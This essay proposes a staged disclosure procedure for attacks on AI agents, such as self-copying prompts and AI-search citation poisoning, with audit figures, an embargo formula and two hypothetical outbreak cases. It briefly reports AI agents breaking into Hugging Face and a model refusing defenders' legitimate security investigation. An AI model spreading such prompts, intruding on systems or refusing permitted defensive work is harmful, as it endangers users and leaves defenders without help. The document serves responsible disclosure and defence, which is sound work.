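Researchers who discover an attack and tell nobody give defenders no head start. Attackers have to find the attack for themselves, but defenders aren't preparing for it. In the mathematical model built by Landolt and colleagues, withholding a new AI system from everyone likewise gives defenders no advantage, because both sides stay where they were.

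### The assembled procedure

The procedure below takes measures that biologists, security researchers and AI companies have mostly used separately and puts them in order. No conference, company or government has adopted it.

| Stage | What the research team does | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review | Shows outside reviewers the plan and the isolated network, and asks whether a less dangerous experiment would answer the question | Before building the attack, and again before restarting after an accident |
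| 2. Private notice | Gives the attack to the few teams able to build a fix; tells other affected developers and a coordinating body that it exists | As soon as the result is confirmed |
| 3. Early warning | Tells the public what kind of system is affected and how to protect it | At once if users can protect themselves or attackers are active; otherwise when a fix is ready |
| 4. Redacted paper | Publishes the measurements, the general method and the tests of defences | By a date set at the time of notice, such as 90 days later |
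| 5. Controlled access | Places the withheld material with a custodian, who vets applicants and tests defences for people without access | From the day the redacted paper appears |
| 6. Dated decision | Decides with the custodian and an independent reviewer whether to release more | On a fixed date, and again at set intervals if the answer is no |

Researchers most often skip the second and third stages. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated to include work from 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computers. Nine used a trick to get past a model's safety training, and none of the nine mentioned reporting it to the model's developer. Only 31 percent of the 54 papers gave defenders any advice, most of it generic, while 91 percent described how the researchers had protected their own experiment.

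### What moves a case forward

Five questions determine how quickly a case goes through these stages and whether it ever reaches full release. The first is how much work the withheld details would leave for an attacker. The wording of a self-copying prompt leaves almost none, while a table of success rates leaves nearly all of it. The answer can change after publication, because an agent that performs poorly today may become dangerous when someone connects it to a better model. Only two of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined acknowledged that future models would increase the potential for abuse. A team should therefore rerun its attack on the newest models before each release.

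The team also needs to know whether a fix exists and how many systems have it, since these determine whether the attack can still spread. The developer should test the fix against both the original attack and reworded versions of it.

The team should next consider whether anyone can recall or update the affected systems. If one company runs them all, it can correct a mistake made at an earlier stage. If people run their own copies, a premature release is permanent, so the team should demand stronger evidence before releasing anything.

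If criminals already use the attack, the public warning should go out immediately, but that doesn't justify releasing everything. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how people can plant public posts so that AI search tools will cite them. Companies already sell this as a service, which is much better evidence that attackers know the method than the common assumption that they must. The paper published its measurements on the grounds that manipulators could buy the know-how anyway while defenders lacked the evidence, but it withheld its templates for generating the posts.

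The team's last question is what each group of defenders needs. Someone who runs an agent at home needs to know which setting to change. A company deciding how urgently to act needs the success rates, and a developer training a model to resist the attack needs its wording. Answering the question separately for each group usually lets the team help most of them without publishing the attack.

Sometimes the team won't know an answer. It should then keep back the enabling details until the next review date and release the rest.

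The team also shouldn't judge its own answers alone, because the researchers have an interest in a striking paper and the affected company has an interest in delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a new AI model. Its members could also reassure outside auditors that they wouldn't lose access for reporting something unflattering. A coordinating body could give the same assurance to a researcher who wants to show that a company's fix doesn't work.

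### How long to give defenders

A head start is useful only if defenders finish before attackers find the attack independently and before the scheduled publication. Commey includes this condition in a model of AI releases, and it carries over to attacks. Suppose defenders install a fix at an average rate of μ per year, attackers rediscover the attack at a rate of λ, and publication comes after τ years. If both times are random with constant rates, the chance that defenders finish first is

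μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's illustrative rate for skilled attackers, λ = 0.95, which means they need a little over a year on average.

| Average time to install the fix | Published after 90 days | Published after 180 days | Published after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Three months | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| One year | 20% | 32% | 44% |

When installation takes three months on average, extending the embargo from 90 days to a year raises the chance from 57 to 80 percent. Keeping the 90-day embargo but cutting the average installation time to one month raises it to 89 percent. Researchers and vendors would often gain more by speeding up installation than by arguing about the length of the embargo, as they tend to do.

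The formula treats all defenders as one group and assumes that the fix works and nobody leaks the attack, so the real chances are probably lower. If most operators will never install the fix, μ is close to zero and no embargo is long enough.

### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose two teams each discover a self-copying prompt. The attacks are equally dangerous in the laboratory. Each infected agent infects three others, and the prompt's text alone is enough to start an outbreak. There is no sign that criminals use either. The cases differ only in who runs the agents and what can be done to protect them.

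| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agents | One provider, on its own servers | Thousands of operators, using open-weight models |
| Best available fix | An update that cuts new infections per agent from 3 to 0.3 | A safer setting that blocks 80 percent of infections |
| Systems with the fix after six months | All | 40 percent |
| New infections per agent after six months | 0.3 | About 2 |
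| Can anyone recall the systems? | Yes | No |

In case A, the team sends the wording to the provider and informs the coordinating body. The team doesn't warn the public yet, because the provider can protect users better than they can protect themselves, and a warning might lead other people to search for the wording. The provider updates every agent within a month. The team then tries the original wording and many variations, confirms that the attack would die out, and publishes the warning, noting that the update is in place. The redacted paper follows on day 90.

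At six months, the team tests the wording on the provider's current agents and those of its competitors. If it almost always fails, the team releases it so that other researchers can check the original result in full. If it works on a competitor's agents, the team has to treat this as a new case and notify that competitor privately.

In case B, no single company can protect everyone, so the public warning comes much sooner, within a week or two. The team names the affected software because only its operators can change the setting, and they can't do so until they know they are affected. Private notice still helps, because the model's developer can train the next version to resist the attack and the makers of agent software can turn the safer setting on by default.

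The redacted paper appears on day 90, as in case A, but at six months the custodian renews the restriction because the attack would still spread with 40 percent of operators protected. After a year the share has risen to 60 percent, but each infected agent would still infect about 1.6 others, so the custodian renews the restriction again. Stopping an outbreak would require about 83 percent of operators to have the setting, and some operators abandoned their agents long ago without switching them off. Meanwhile the team has released its test environment and the outcome of every trial, and the custodian runs the attack against any defence that a developer submits.

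Case A therefore ends with full publication, while case B may never reach it. A calendar date works in case A because the provider can finish the repair by then. In case B, old copies don't become safe just because time passes, so each date only calls for another measurement. The public learns of the attack earlier in case B but ends up with fewer details.

If criminals began using either attack, both teams would warn the public that day. In case A, the provider could also suspend the agents' ability to send messages until the update was ready. In case B, the custodian would share the wording with more defenders, such as companies that filter email, but would still not publish it.

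### Does delay leave users exposed?

*AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, makes the usual case for openness, that if researchers stopped publishing tools for simulating attacks, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated tools. This argument is persuasive for general testing tools, which defenders can use to find unknown weaknesses in their own systems, but less persuasive for a finished self-copying prompt, which mainly reveals a weakness the researchers have already found. Even *AVISE* recommends telling vendors about specific flaws well before publication.

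The staged procedure delays publication of the attack's wording, which users don't need to protect themselves. The delay mainly harms defenders whom nobody thought to give early access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus model. According to Happe and colleagues, its cybersecurity safeguards led it to refuse, so the staff switched to an open-weight model. An operator in the middle of an outbreak might have no such alternative, so a custodian should have someone on call who can approve an urgent request within hours.

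### Is staging futile once people know the idea?

Five organisations replicated GPT-2 within six months of its announcement, and a self-copying prompt is probably much easier to recreate than a large language model was in 2019. A determined expert who reads a redacted paper may well recreate the prompt within months.

Staging can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop that expert, because it can keep the attack from people who would only copy and paste it, and in case A the provider needs just a month. GPT-2 is also weak evidence that withholding is futile, since OpenAI knew of only five replications, while many people could have used a finished copy.

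The objection is stronger in case B, where the restriction may last for years and somebody else will probably publish a similar attack before it ends. If that happens, the custodian should compare the two attacks. The original should be published if the public version is just as effective, because the restriction then protects nobody, but it may still be worth withholding if the public version is weaker.

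### Rules that bind only the careful

Happe and colleagues concede that criminals ignore voluntary codes. Many researchers ignore them too, which is a more awkward problem. Happe and Cito found that 57 percent of the 54 papers they studied acknowledged that the work could be misused, but only 15 percent reported a concrete step to prevent it. Code was released with 39 percent of the papers, and another 11 percent printed attack prompts without the full code. Only 7 percent said that code had been withheld or access restricted for security reasons. Most of these papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so the figures show what researchers do without firm rules. It is too early to know whether the new rules will change this.

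Under these conditions, a careful team can lose credit to a careless one. Partnership on AI noted that researchers fear a competitor will publish first while a review holds up their own paper. Conferences could reduce that risk by recognising the date a team gave its result to the coordinating body. They could also refuse attack papers whose authors don't explain what they released and why. In a further 43 percent of the papers in the audit, the authors didn't say whether their code was available, and requiring a statement would at least make them decide what to release.

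Binding law could reach companies that don't need a conference to publish their work, but an earlier attempt went badly. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added software for breaking into computers to their list. Happe and colleagues report that the controls hindered researchers who shared vulnerabilities across borders or took part in international reward schemes for finding them. After protests from researchers and large vendors, the United States declined to apply the rules as written, and the members narrowed them. Without an explicit exemption for private notice, a law on self-propagating attacks could make it illegal to warn a foreign developer whose agents are at risk.
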